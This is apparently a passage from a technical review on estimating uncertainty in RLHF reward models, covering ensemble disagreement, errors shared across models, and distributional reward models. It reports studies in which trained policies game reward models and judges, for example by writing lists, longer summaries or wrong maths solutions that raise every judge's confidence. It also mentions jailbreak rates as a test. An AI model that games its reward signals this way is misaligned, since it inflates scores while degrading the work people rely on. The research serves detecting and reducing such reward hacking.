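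A better simulated customer would fix the dynamics but not necessarily the reward. In the same study, automatic rule-based rewards were unrelated to the quality people perceived. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of learned text environments, describes a shift from simple success signals to dedicated reward models as simulated users become more lifelike. An agent trained with both a learned simulator and a learned reward model can exploit errors in both, and replaying its actions in the real environment will expose only the errors in the dynamics.

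## Does disagreement reveal reward errors?

An uncertainty penalty based on an ensemble works only if the reward models disagree about the responses they score wrongly. Many rules for choosing which comparisons to label also depend on this. In Lu and colleagues' tests of model-based reinforcement learning, uncertainty tracked error fairly well even for policies that exploited the model, with rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.79.

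The evidence for reward models is weaker. Disagreement reveals some serious errors, but reward models trained on the same comparisons often make the same mistake, which disagreement can't reveal.

### Why shared errors are invisible

Suppose that each of K reward models scores a response with an error that averages zero and has a variance of 1, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. Such errors behave like the sum of two parts:

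error of model i = c + uᵢ.

The shared part c is the same for every model and has variance ρ. The individual parts uᵢ are independent of each other and of c, and each has variance 1 − ρ.

Averaging the K scores leaves c as it was and divides the variance of the individual parts by K. The error of the ensemble's mean score therefore has

variance = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

Disagreement depends only on differences between the models' scores. Subtracting one score from another cancels the true reward but also c, so the expected variance between the scores is 1 − ρ. The table gives the resulting standard deviations for an ensemble of five.

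| Correlation between errors | Real error of the mean score | Visible disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.22 |

As the correlation rises, the real error grows and the disagreement shrinks. Adding models barely helps. With a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand models would still have a real error of 0.89 and a disagreement of 0.45.

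Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the scores alone can recover the error that all the models share. Suppose all five models score a flattering answer 4 and a plain answer 3. People may prefer the flattering answer by one point, or every model may overrate it by two points. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as a new human judgement or an automatic check, can tell the cases apart.

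Optimisation then exploits the shared part of the errors. In the earlier example of 100 equally good responses, a single reward model overrated the winner by 2.51 on average. The mean of five models would overrate it by only 1.12 if their errors were independent, but by 2.30 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large for every response, the models disagree no more about the winner than about any other response, so a disagreement penalty would only add noise to the choice.

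Real errors vary in size from response to response, so the penalty may still work. If both parts of the error grow on unfamiliar responses, disagreement will underestimate the error but still rank responses correctly by error. Experiments are needed to show whether the two parts do grow together.

### Ensembles fine-tuned from one language model

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialized final layer, and trained on a different random half of the comparisons.

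They first used the ensemble to choose which labels to reveal from about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that looked most informative. After 4,096 labels, neither choosing by disagreement nor Thompson sampling had done significantly better than choosing at random. Melo and colleagues attributed a similar failure to near-identical comparisons, but that explanation fits less well here because each choice came from a fresh random sample.

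In their second experiment, Gleave and Irving tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them. They then trained ensembles on some of these labels and measured how far each prediction was from the true probability. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. They calculate that even at the higher correlation, disagreement explains only about 13% of the variance in the error.

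They suggest that ensembles of thousands might do well enough, which seems optimistic. A larger ensemble gives a more precise estimate of the variance between its members, but 42 members already reduce the relative standard error of that estimate to about 22%, from 100% with three. Most of the sampling noise was gone but the correlation was still low, which suggests that the members shared many of their errors.

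The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, annotators chose that summary about 70% of the time. But calibration is averaged over many comparisons, so it doesn't show that each prediction is accurate. If an ensemble predicts 70% for two comparisons whose true probabilities are 95% and 45%, it is perfectly calibrated across the pair but wrong by 25 points on each.

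Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretraining was the cause. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the reward model stays close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps the ensemble members similar. They proposed pretraining several language models separately. Their experiments covered only summaries and models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The summaries came from an existing dataset, so none came from a policy that had learned to exploit the reward models' errors.

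### Varying the pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, carried out the proposal. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. They could combine these into ensembles whose members differed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning.

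The 25 models performed similarly on held-out data. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, the largest ones predicted human choices with 71.4% accuracy and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

Differences appeared once a reward model was used to select responses. Eisenstein and colleagues picked the best of 64 summaries according to one model, then scored the winner with the others. The selecting model scored the winner 2.21 points above an average summary. This gain was 89% as large under models with the same pretraining and 76% as large under models with different pretraining. An ensemble that varies only in fine-tuning therefore detects less than half of the exaggeration that different pretraining exposes, and neither kind of ensemble can detect exaggeration that all 25 models share.

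The more varied ensembles also chose better summaries. The table shows how often each ensemble's top choice from 64 summaries beat an ordinary summary from the same policy, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward models (3 billion parameters) | Mean score | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | not applicable |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 89.5% |

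Almost all of the gain came from averaging more varied models, and subtracting their disagreement added very little. Results from reinforcement learning were similar. With reward models of 770 million parameters and the weakest KL penalty, the larger model's average score was 1.43 for policies trained on a single reward model, 1.56 with an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning, and 2.04 with one that varied in pretraining. Penalising disagreement in the pretraining ensemble gave 2.02. In best-of-64 with the smallest reward models, the penalty raised the pretraining ensemble's win rate slightly, from 72.1% to 73.1%.

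Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained policies wrote. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of responses were lists, and lists were about as common among rejected responses as among preferred ones. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training against a single member had the same effect for three of the ensemble's five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. On another task, which rewarded factual consistency, every policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers.

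The lists are the most troubling case for uncertainty penalties. The comparisons contained almost no evidence that people like lists, so a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should have been high. Instead, the ensemble members extrapolated in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data, and they expect the same weakness in dropout and epistemic neural networks. A Gaussian process like PILCO's becomes more uncertain with distance from the training data by construction, but nothing guarantees this in an ensemble of neural networks.

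Disagreement did help show when the policy was moving toward responses unlike the reward models' training data. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses became less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining. But the models still all rated lists and long summaries as improvements.

### Why synthetic labels gave better results

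These findings are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues, who found no overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with pessimistic ensembles, probably mainly because they took their labels from a gold reward model. If the gold model scores lists highly and every proxy learns to do the same, a policy that writes lists raises its gold score, which counts as a success in the experiment. With human labels, someone reading the responses can recognise a bias as an error even if all the reward models have learned it.

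Results from a second evaluator support this explanation. The larger reward model used to judge the main results was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated some comparisons with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences. Ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking, and win rates fell as policies moved further from their starting point.

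Random label flips are also milder than the consistent biases of real annotators, who may favour long or confident answers when short of time. Training length may have contributed too. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL weight, while Coste and colleagues tracked KL divergence and reward during training. A policy partway through training may not yet exploit the worst reward errors possible at its current KL divergence.

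### How much current models share

The reward models in these experiments are small and old. Recent studies of language models used as judges give some idea of how much newer models share errors. These studies often convert the correlation ρ between the errors of K judges into an effective number of independent judges, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). Averaging that many judges with independent errors would be as accurate as averaging the K correlated judges.

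*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges on 1,133 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges on a different task, making them equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

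Using different models only partly reduces shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

These correlations may be somewhat too high. If the official answer to a test item is wrong, every good judge appears to make the same mistake, and Afrin and Shihab show that this noise looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. But the correlations were measured on ordinary test items. They could be much higher on responses from a policy trained against several judges, because the training rewards responses that all of them overrate.

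*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this happening with models from four developers. A language model was trained on school maths problems, and its reward was the four models' average confidence that its solution was right. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising. The policy had apparently found ways of writing that raised all four models' confidence in wrong solutions.

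This is some of the best evidence that different pretraining is not enough, but it has two weaknesses. The four evaluators were not trained on human preferences, and one of them was the model being trained. The reward was also a plain average, so the experiment did not test a penalty for disagreement, which might have helped if the evaluators disagreed more as accuracy fell.

The reward model and the policy can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a judge tends to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect is strongest for models from the same provider or family as the judge. Switching to a reward model from another family is not a simple fix, because *RewardBench 2* finds that such reward models often fail to improve the policy at all.

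### Comparing ways of estimating uncertainty

*RewardUQ* found that no uncertainty method was consistently best, so replacing ensembles with another estimate may not help. The paper also found that gains from larger models tailed off, and it attributes this to overconfidence. As models grew, they made many more confident correct predictions, but their confident mistakes did not decline nearly as fast. In one set-up, the uncertainty ranges of an ensemble of small output networks became much less reliable when the starting model reached 32 billion parameters.

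That is discouraging for anyone who hopes scale will fix the problem. However, each ensemble in *RewardUQ* builds on a single pretrained network, so the comparison doesn't test ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, the one change that clearly helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compares more methods, including its own, UARM, which predicts a range of possible ratings for each response. The paper ranked the test responses by each method's uncertainty and measured the prediction error on the more certain half. The table gives the average squared error on three datasets.

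| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The ensemble cuts squared error most on UltraFeedback, by 68%, but mostly by picking responses that are easy to rate. The paper also reports R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain. Together, the two measures imply that the ratings in the ensemble's chosen half had 62% less variance than those in a random half. R² rose only from 0.563 to 0.632 on UltraFeedback and from 0.357 to 0.395 on HelpSteer, while UARM reached 0.794 and 0.543 on the same datasets.

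UARM's lead does not carry over easily to ordinary reward models. It trains on numerical ratings, which give it a measured target, while ordinary reward models train on comparisons, which do not. The held-out ratings used to set the width of its ranges also come from the same source as its training data. The paper warns that a large shift in the policy's responses could make the ranges unreliable, which is when they are needed for a penalty. Its abstract reports less reward hacking, but its experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts ratings, and it leaves wider tests of the trained policies to future work.

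Afrin and Shihab ran a small test that involves selection and has known correct answers. A weak language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and different rules used five reward models to choose one answer per problem. Averaging all five models inflated the chosen answer's score less than using a single model did. The plain average chose a correct answer to 12 problems, while the lowest-score rule and the uncertainty penalty each chose a correct answer to 13. With so few correct answers available, the test could have missed a modest benefit over the plain average, but it showed no sign of a large one.

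### Using disagreement to search for faulty responses

Disagreement may be more useful for finding errors than for correcting every score. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a language model to look for responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. They pair each of these responses with an ordinary one, marking the ordinary one as preferred without human labeling. They then add the pairs to the training data and retrain the reward model.

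The first experiment tested when disagreement indicates low quality, using two reward models that differed only in their random seed and a gold model as the measure of true quality. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05, so penalizing disagreement there would mostly add noise. On the responses the search found, the correlation was −0.70.

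Very high disagreement was therefore a good warning of reward errors, but low or moderate disagreement was little help in detecting them. Part of the −0.70 arises because the search looks for responses that the second model scores low. A large gap therefore mostly reflects a low score from the second model, and that model was usually right.

The search also worked on three large reward models near the top of RewardBench at the time. Human judges agreed that the response it found was worse than the alternative in 79% to 100% of cases. For responses from a policy trained too long against the same reward model, the figure was at most 24%. Many of the faults were obvious to a reader, which shows that a high benchmark score does not ensure reliability on unusual text.

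Retraining made the reward models harder to exploit. On real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic test, the retrained model did at least as well as an ensemble, whether the ensemble used its mean score or the mean minus a disagreement penalty. The best policy trained with it was only slightly better than the others, so the main benefit was that performance held up for longer. The process took about three times the computing time of standard RLHF.

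This method is a good use of disagreement because it acts only on extreme cases and doesn't need an estimate of the error's size. Like a penalty, it can go wrong when the first reward model scores an unusual response correctly and the second does not. Retraining then makes the first model repeat the second one's mistake. Sending a sample of the responses to human annotators would catch such mistakes.

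The search cannot find responses that both reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. It stopped finding new faults after two rounds of retraining, which is good evidence that the reward model had lost most of the errors the other model didn't share, but not that it had lost the shared ones. If both models overrate lists, for example, a policy trained against this reward model could still turn half its answers into lists.

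### The measurement that would settle it

None of these experiments directly measures whether disagreement tracks the true reward error on responses that a policy has optimised. Gleave and Irving correlated disagreement with error, but on responses that no policy had optimised. Eisenstein and colleagues optimised policies and varied the pretraining, but did not report how closely disagreement tracked the error of each score. Zhang and colleagues tracked uncertainty as a policy overoptimised and found that it rose with the gap between proxy and gold scores, but that gap leaves out any error the gold model shares with the proxies.

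A decisive test would resemble the one Lu and colleagues ran on dynamics models. Researchers would fine-tune several reward models of current size on the same human comparisons, starting from language models with different pretraining. They would then train policies against these reward models without an uncertainty penalty and save responses at several stages of training. New annotators would compare the saved responses with ordinary ones to measure how much better people find them. The overestimate would be the advantage the reward models predict for the saved responses minus the advantage implied by people's choices.

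The result to report is the correlation between disagreement and overestimation among responses to the same prompt. Overestimation matters more than underestimation because a policy exploits scores that are too high and avoids those that are too low. Ideally, two independent groups would annotate the responses, since noise in a single group's judgements would look like an error that all the reward models share. Both groups should have more time or expertise than the original annotators, or they may repeat the biases that the reward models learned.

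For maths or programming, researchers could run a cheaper version now by replacing the annotators with an automatic checker. This version would not cover flattery, length or formatting, where shared errors seem most likely.

A correlation of 0.6 or more between disagreement and reward error on heavily optimised responses would make disagreement about as informative for reward models as it is for dynamics models, and would give penalties a sound basis. This average correlation could still mislead, because a policy trained for long enough ends up producing the responses whose rewards are most overestimated without being penalised. If the reward models agree about those responses, a stronger penalty will not remove them, and the developer will need different annotators or a different kind of check.

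## Can comparisons separate noise from ignorance?

Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble makes sense only if the disagreement reflects ignorance, which more data could reduce, rather than noise in the annotators' choices. Ensembles of dynamics models can separate the two because engineers measure every outcome. An annotator's choice between two responses provides far less information. It doesn't determine the level or scale of the rewards, and when annotators split evenly, the labels don't show why. These problems would remain even if the ensemble members' errors were completely independent.

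### Level: agreement that looks like disagreement

Suppose one reward model scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both predict that annotators will prefer the first response 73% of the time, so no comparison of these responses could favour one model over the other. Yet each response's two scores have a variance of 4, so the rule that Coste and colleagues used, with λ at 0.5, subtracts two points from each response.

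An equal loss for every response to a prompt would be harmless because it would not change the ranking. The losses become unequal once the models really differ about something. In the table, each model scores one of the two new responses a point higher than the baseline and the other no higher.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Variance of the scores | Variance of the lead over the baseline | Mean − 0.5 × variance of the scores |
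|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The evidence for B and C is equally good, but C ends up two points ahead because model 1 happens to have the higher level. Taking the lowest score is no better, because model 2 always gives the lowest score and the ensemble's scores are then the same as model 2's alone.

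One remedy is to centre the scores during training. *RewardUQ* adds a loss term that penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. The first model's scores can shift to 0.5 and −0.5, which reduces their sum from 9 to zero and keeps the one-point lead. The second model's scores shift to the same values. The paper credits this term to Eisenstein and colleagues and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook. However, the term acts only on the training pairs, so it can't guarantee that the models' scores will share a common level on a new prompt. Subtracting each model's overall average score is even less effective, because comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for every prompt.

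A more reliable remedy is to choose a baseline response for each prompt, subtract each model's score for it from that model's scores for the other responses, and measure the spread of the differences. This cancels the constant exactly, as does the reference in Zhu and colleagues' penalty. But uncertainty about the baseline now affects every response, so a strange baseline would make them all look uncertain. Averaging the baseline score over several ordinary responses from the reference policy should reduce this problem.

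*RewardUQ* gives each response's score its own uncertainty range, then combines the two into a range for the preference probability. For the models that score the pair (5, 4) and (1, 0), ranges of one standard deviation would put that probability between 1% and 99.9%, even though both models predict 73%. Centring fixes this example, but it's generally safer to calculate the range for the score difference directly, because errors that raise both scores equally don't affect the choice.

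### Scale: noise without a unit

Some reward models predict a mean and a standard deviation for each response, as the networks in PETS do for the next state. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, fit such a model to comparisons. If the rewards of responses a and b follow independent normal distributions, the chance that a has the higher reward is

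P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 1 with a combined noise of 1 gives 84%, and so does a lead of 10 with a combined noise of 10. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged, so the labels can't determine the scale. The network's starting weights, the regularisation and the length of training determine it instead.

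This matters for variance penalties because rescaling the rewards can change which response ranks higher. Suppose response A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, while B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting half the variance gives 1.0 for A and 1.9 for B, so B ranks higher. Dividing all four numbers by ten changes no predicted preference, but the penalised rewards become 0.28 for A and 0.20 for B, so A ranks higher. A penalty based on the standard deviation would keep the order at both scales, although its strength relative to the KL penalty would still change.

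A dynamics model's predictions cannot be rescaled this way. If the model predicts a speed of 2.0 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.3, multiplying both by ten gives a prediction of 20 metres per second, which the next measurement would show to be wrong.

The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale a little better because its logistic curve has a set steepness. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) averages this curve over normally distributed rewards. Even then, a lead of 1 with no noise and a lead of 2 with a combined noise of about 2.8 both give the leading response a roughly 73% chance of being preferred. *RewardUQ* notes that the usual Bradley-Terry model treats the reward as a fixed number and attributes all the randomness to the annotator's choice. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward is then ignorance by definition, although a developer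 who assumes noisy rewards can call some of it noise.

Comparing the same responses many times in different pairings would help, because a noisy response pulls all its comparisons towards 50%. With n responses to a prompt, there are n means and n variances to estimate, but the overall level and scale can be set arbitrarily, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. At least four responses are needed for the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairings to be as numerous as the unknowns. Preference datasets often have just two responses per prompt, so any noise estimate has to come from what the network has learned on other prompts.

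### What a 50% prediction can mean

When a reward model gives a response a 50% chance of beating another, the prediction reflects ignorance only if the training data contains nothing relevant. The model may also predict 50% because the two responses are equally good, the raters are careless, or two groups of raters have opposite tastes.

An ensemble can separate ignorance from noise with BALD, the measure Melo and colleagues used to choose what to label. The entropy of a probability p, in bits, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. In the table, the total is the entropy of the members' average prediction, and the noise is the average entropy of their individual predictions. BALD is the total minus the noise, and it measures ignorance.

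The ignorance term is the binary-label counterpart of the variance between dynamics models' means.

| Two members' predictions | Total | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

This calculation uses predicted probabilities, so the arbitrary level of each member's rewards cancels out and the unit of the rewards doesn't matter. But it detects ignorance only if the ensemble members disagree where they lack data. *RewardUQ* found that small reward models' predictions cluster around 50%. If every member predicts 50% for a response in a language that none of them trained on, the result is one bit of noise and no ignorance, and a penalty on the ignorance term would have no effect.

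The noise term also doesn't show what caused the noise. Suppose a different, randomly chosen rater labels each comparison. If half the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B, the labels look exactly like those from raters who all toss a coin. The mean and variance of a speed can vary independently, but the variance of a yes-or-no label is always p(1 − p), so once p is known, the variance adds no information about what kind of noise produced the labels.

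### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the annotator's income or the instructions they received. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

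Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the answer's value by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20%. The average gain is 1.2 points, so the chatbot should mention it. If the minority gained only two points, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot should not. In both cases, the answer that mentions the grant wins 20% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to determine which response has the higher average value. Standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average chance of beating another response.

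Their alternative predicts a distribution of values for each response, either a normal distribution or probabilities over a fixed set of values. They say the distribution's variance represents hidden context, not ignorance from limited data, so it may stay above zero even with infinite data.

They tested it on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The reward model was trained only on the choices, without the raters' instructions. To measure the effect of the hidden instruction, they calculated r², the share of the variation in value that the response explains. The version with normal distributions gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since r² is a ratio of variances, the free scale cancels. But the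 two versions gave 0.89 and 0.63 on the same helpfulness labels, so r² is better for comparing datasets than for measuring how much hidden context one dataset has.

They also scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The jailbreak rate in the table is how often the reward model scored the harmful response higher. The cautious versions use the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution.

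| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, lowest 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

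Scoring responses cautiously cut the jailbreak rate by more than half in the best case, with little loss of accuracy. Part of this reduction offset a higher starting rate, because the distributional models' mean scores favoured harmful responses more often than the ordinary model's scores did. No policy was trained against these scores, so the test doesn't show whether the benefit would persist under optimisation. The model trained only on harmlessness labels did far better on jailbreaks, which suggests that a developer who knows what each rater was asked should use that information directly.

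### Predicting the spread of ratings

Numerical ratings fix the level and scale of the reward, which comparisons leave free. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes URM, a model trained on HelpSteer 2, a dataset with scores for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. URM predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute, and one version uses the same kind of likelihood loss as PETS. Its noise estimate is therefore in rating points, and a developer can check it against new ratings.

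Another version draws a score from the predicted distribution and trains on its squared distance from the real rating. That loss pushes the standard deviation towards zero, the same fault Singh found in the code for a four-legged robot. Lou and colleagues derive this effect and report that the standard deviation fell to around 0.01. They argue that it then reflects familiarity with the input more than the spread of human ratings. This version still scored higher on RewardBench than the likelihood version (92.9 against 91.7), so a good benchmark score is not evidence of a good noise estimate.

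Even the likelihood version doesn't isolate noise. Lou and colleagues used multiplication problems as unfamiliar inputs, and the predicted variance was much larger for these than for familiar conversations. But the three multiplication examples they print all have correct answers, so careful raters would agree on them. The predicted variance was meant to measure disagreement between people, but here it seems to reflect the model's ignorance instead.

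A three-member ensemble of URMs also disagreed more on the multiplication problems. A variance that mixes noise and ignorance can still be useful. When Lou and colleagues trained a policy with PPO and no uncertainty penalty, it beat the starting model 60.2% of the time, and penalising responses above an uncertainty threshold raised that win rate substantially. In another test, they used URM to rank the policy's own responses in pairs. Training on all the pairs could make the policy worse, but training on only the less uncertain half made it better than a policy trained with the recommended reward model. These experiments don't show which kind of uncertainty the filter was removing.

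*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) also starts from ratings but doesn't assume a normal distribution. Its model predicts a series of quantiles for each attribute. For the 10% quantile, the loss is 0.9 per point when the prediction is too high and 0.1 per point when it is too low, so the prediction settles where about a tenth of ratings fall below it. The predicted distribution can therefore have two peaks, one for people who like a response and one for people who don't.

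A second network then takes a weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles, with weights that depend on the prompt. This pairs the lowest helpfulness ratings with the lowest harmlessness ratings. If the raters who find an answer most helpful also find it most harmful, the two ratings should partly cancel, and the combined distribution will be too wide.

Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size and 90.8 for a rating-based model that outputs single numbers. Nearly all of the gain therefore seems to come from using ratings and attributes rather than from predicting a distribution. For reinforcement learning, Dorka averages −exp(−λr) over the predicted rewards. With λ = 1/β, this ranks responses exactly as Hahami and colleagues' adversarial formula does, but the spread in rewards comes from human disagreement instead of an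 ensemble. The resulting policy produced fewer extremely bad responses.

### One score for both kinds of uncertainty

Sun and colleagues' model, PURM, learns its means and standard deviations from comparisons alone. Shrinking the standard deviations lowers the loss on comparisons the model predicts correctly and raises it on those it predicts wrongly. The noise estimate therefore reflects how often the model gets similar comparisons wrong, whether because raters are inconsistent or because the network fits the comparisons badly.

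Sun and colleagues don't penalise the standard deviation itself. They measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses:

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves the overlap unchanged, which solves the scale problem. The level problem remains, because the penalty averages a response's overlap with responses to many other prompts.

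A more serious weakness is that the overlap penalty can worsen overoptimisation by favouring responses whose high scores are mistakes. Suppose every other response has a mean of 0, and all standard deviations are 1. A new response scored 0 overlaps completely with the others, so with Sun and colleagues' penalty weight of 10 it loses 10 points. A response scored 4 has an overlap of 0.14 and loses only 1.4 points, even if its score is wrong.

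To test for noise, the PURM paper reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the model learned the opposite preference with growing confidence. An ensemble's disagreement didn't follow this pattern. Disagreement is supposed to measure ignorance, so it shouldn't be expected to peak when labels are noisiest, though the paper counts this result against the ensemble. A second test does show a real failure of the ensemble, because its uncertainty was about the same on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese as on ordinary chat, while PURM's was higher on all four than on chat.

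The two tests also show that PURM's single number isn't enough to identify the cause of the uncertainty. Reversed labels and unfamiliar text may both raise the overlap simply by pulling the mean scores together.

PURM's overlap penalty did work in training. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy and had a language model compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps with PURM, and at 49.1% after 640 steps with an ordinary reward model. The best of three ways of using a five-member ensemble reached 50.3%. Penalising PURM's standard deviation gave worse results than penalising the overlap. Given the weakness above, it isn't clear why the overlap penalty helped, and a test on responses with known reward errors would be more informative than another win rate.

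### Variance from training randomness

In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same 50,000 comparisons with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to a single answer about who created Superman. This spread comes from randomness in training, and some of it may be constant offsets between the models' scores. It doesn't show what a different group of annotators would have chosen.

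They use the variance to weight the limit on how far the policy can move, so that probabilities change less for responses with uncertain rewards:

average of σ² · log(π/π₀) ≤ ε.

They give the best policy as proportional to π₀ · exp(R/(βσ²)), where R is the estimated reward, and compare R/σ² to the Sharpe ratio, a measure of an investment's return for its risk. That formula depends on the free level. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 2 and variances of 1 and 4, the ratios are 1 and 0.5, which favours the first. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes the ratios to −2 and −0.25, which favours the second. Requiring the probabilities to add up to one changes the exponent to (R − c)/(βσ²), apart from a constant. Because c moves with the level, the exact solution avoids this problem, but the simpler formula doesn't.

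In a simulation with 1,000 possible responses and reward variances from 3 to 100, the weighted limit cut the standard deviation of the policy's true return from 0.13 to 0.04 and left the average unchanged at 4.64. The weighted limit made little difference when the variances ranged only from 70 to 100. The simulation draws each reward error independently around the true value, so it leaves out errors that all reward models share.

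### Caution, or a bias against contested answers

Dorka argues for penalising responses on which people disagree, because even occasional bad answers drive users away. The jailbreak results support this, since a response that is helpful by one standard and harmful by another should often be avoided. The Pell Grant example shows the drawback of such a penalty. The table compares that example with a strict diet plan that most users like but that is dangerous for a minority. The values in the table are invented and are relative to an answer that leaves the topic out.

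| Answer | Value to 80% of users | Value to 20% of users | Mean | Standard deviation | Comparisons won against leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant information | −1 | 10 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 20% |
| Strict diet plan | 3.4 | −7.6 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 80% |

Any penalty based on the mean and variance treats the two answers identically. With a weight of 1 on the standard deviation, both score −3.2, and the policy drops the grant information along with the diet plan. A rule based on the worst outcomes would distinguish them, because nobody loses more than one point from the grant information. But that rule requires the sizes of the gains and losses, and comparisons show only that the diet plan is popular and the grant information is not.

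Penalising the worst 1% of outcomes also lets a small group determine an answer's score, even if only 2% of raters strongly dislike it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters already have an incentive to misreport their preferences under a Borda count, and scoring by a low quantile would probably strengthen that incentive.

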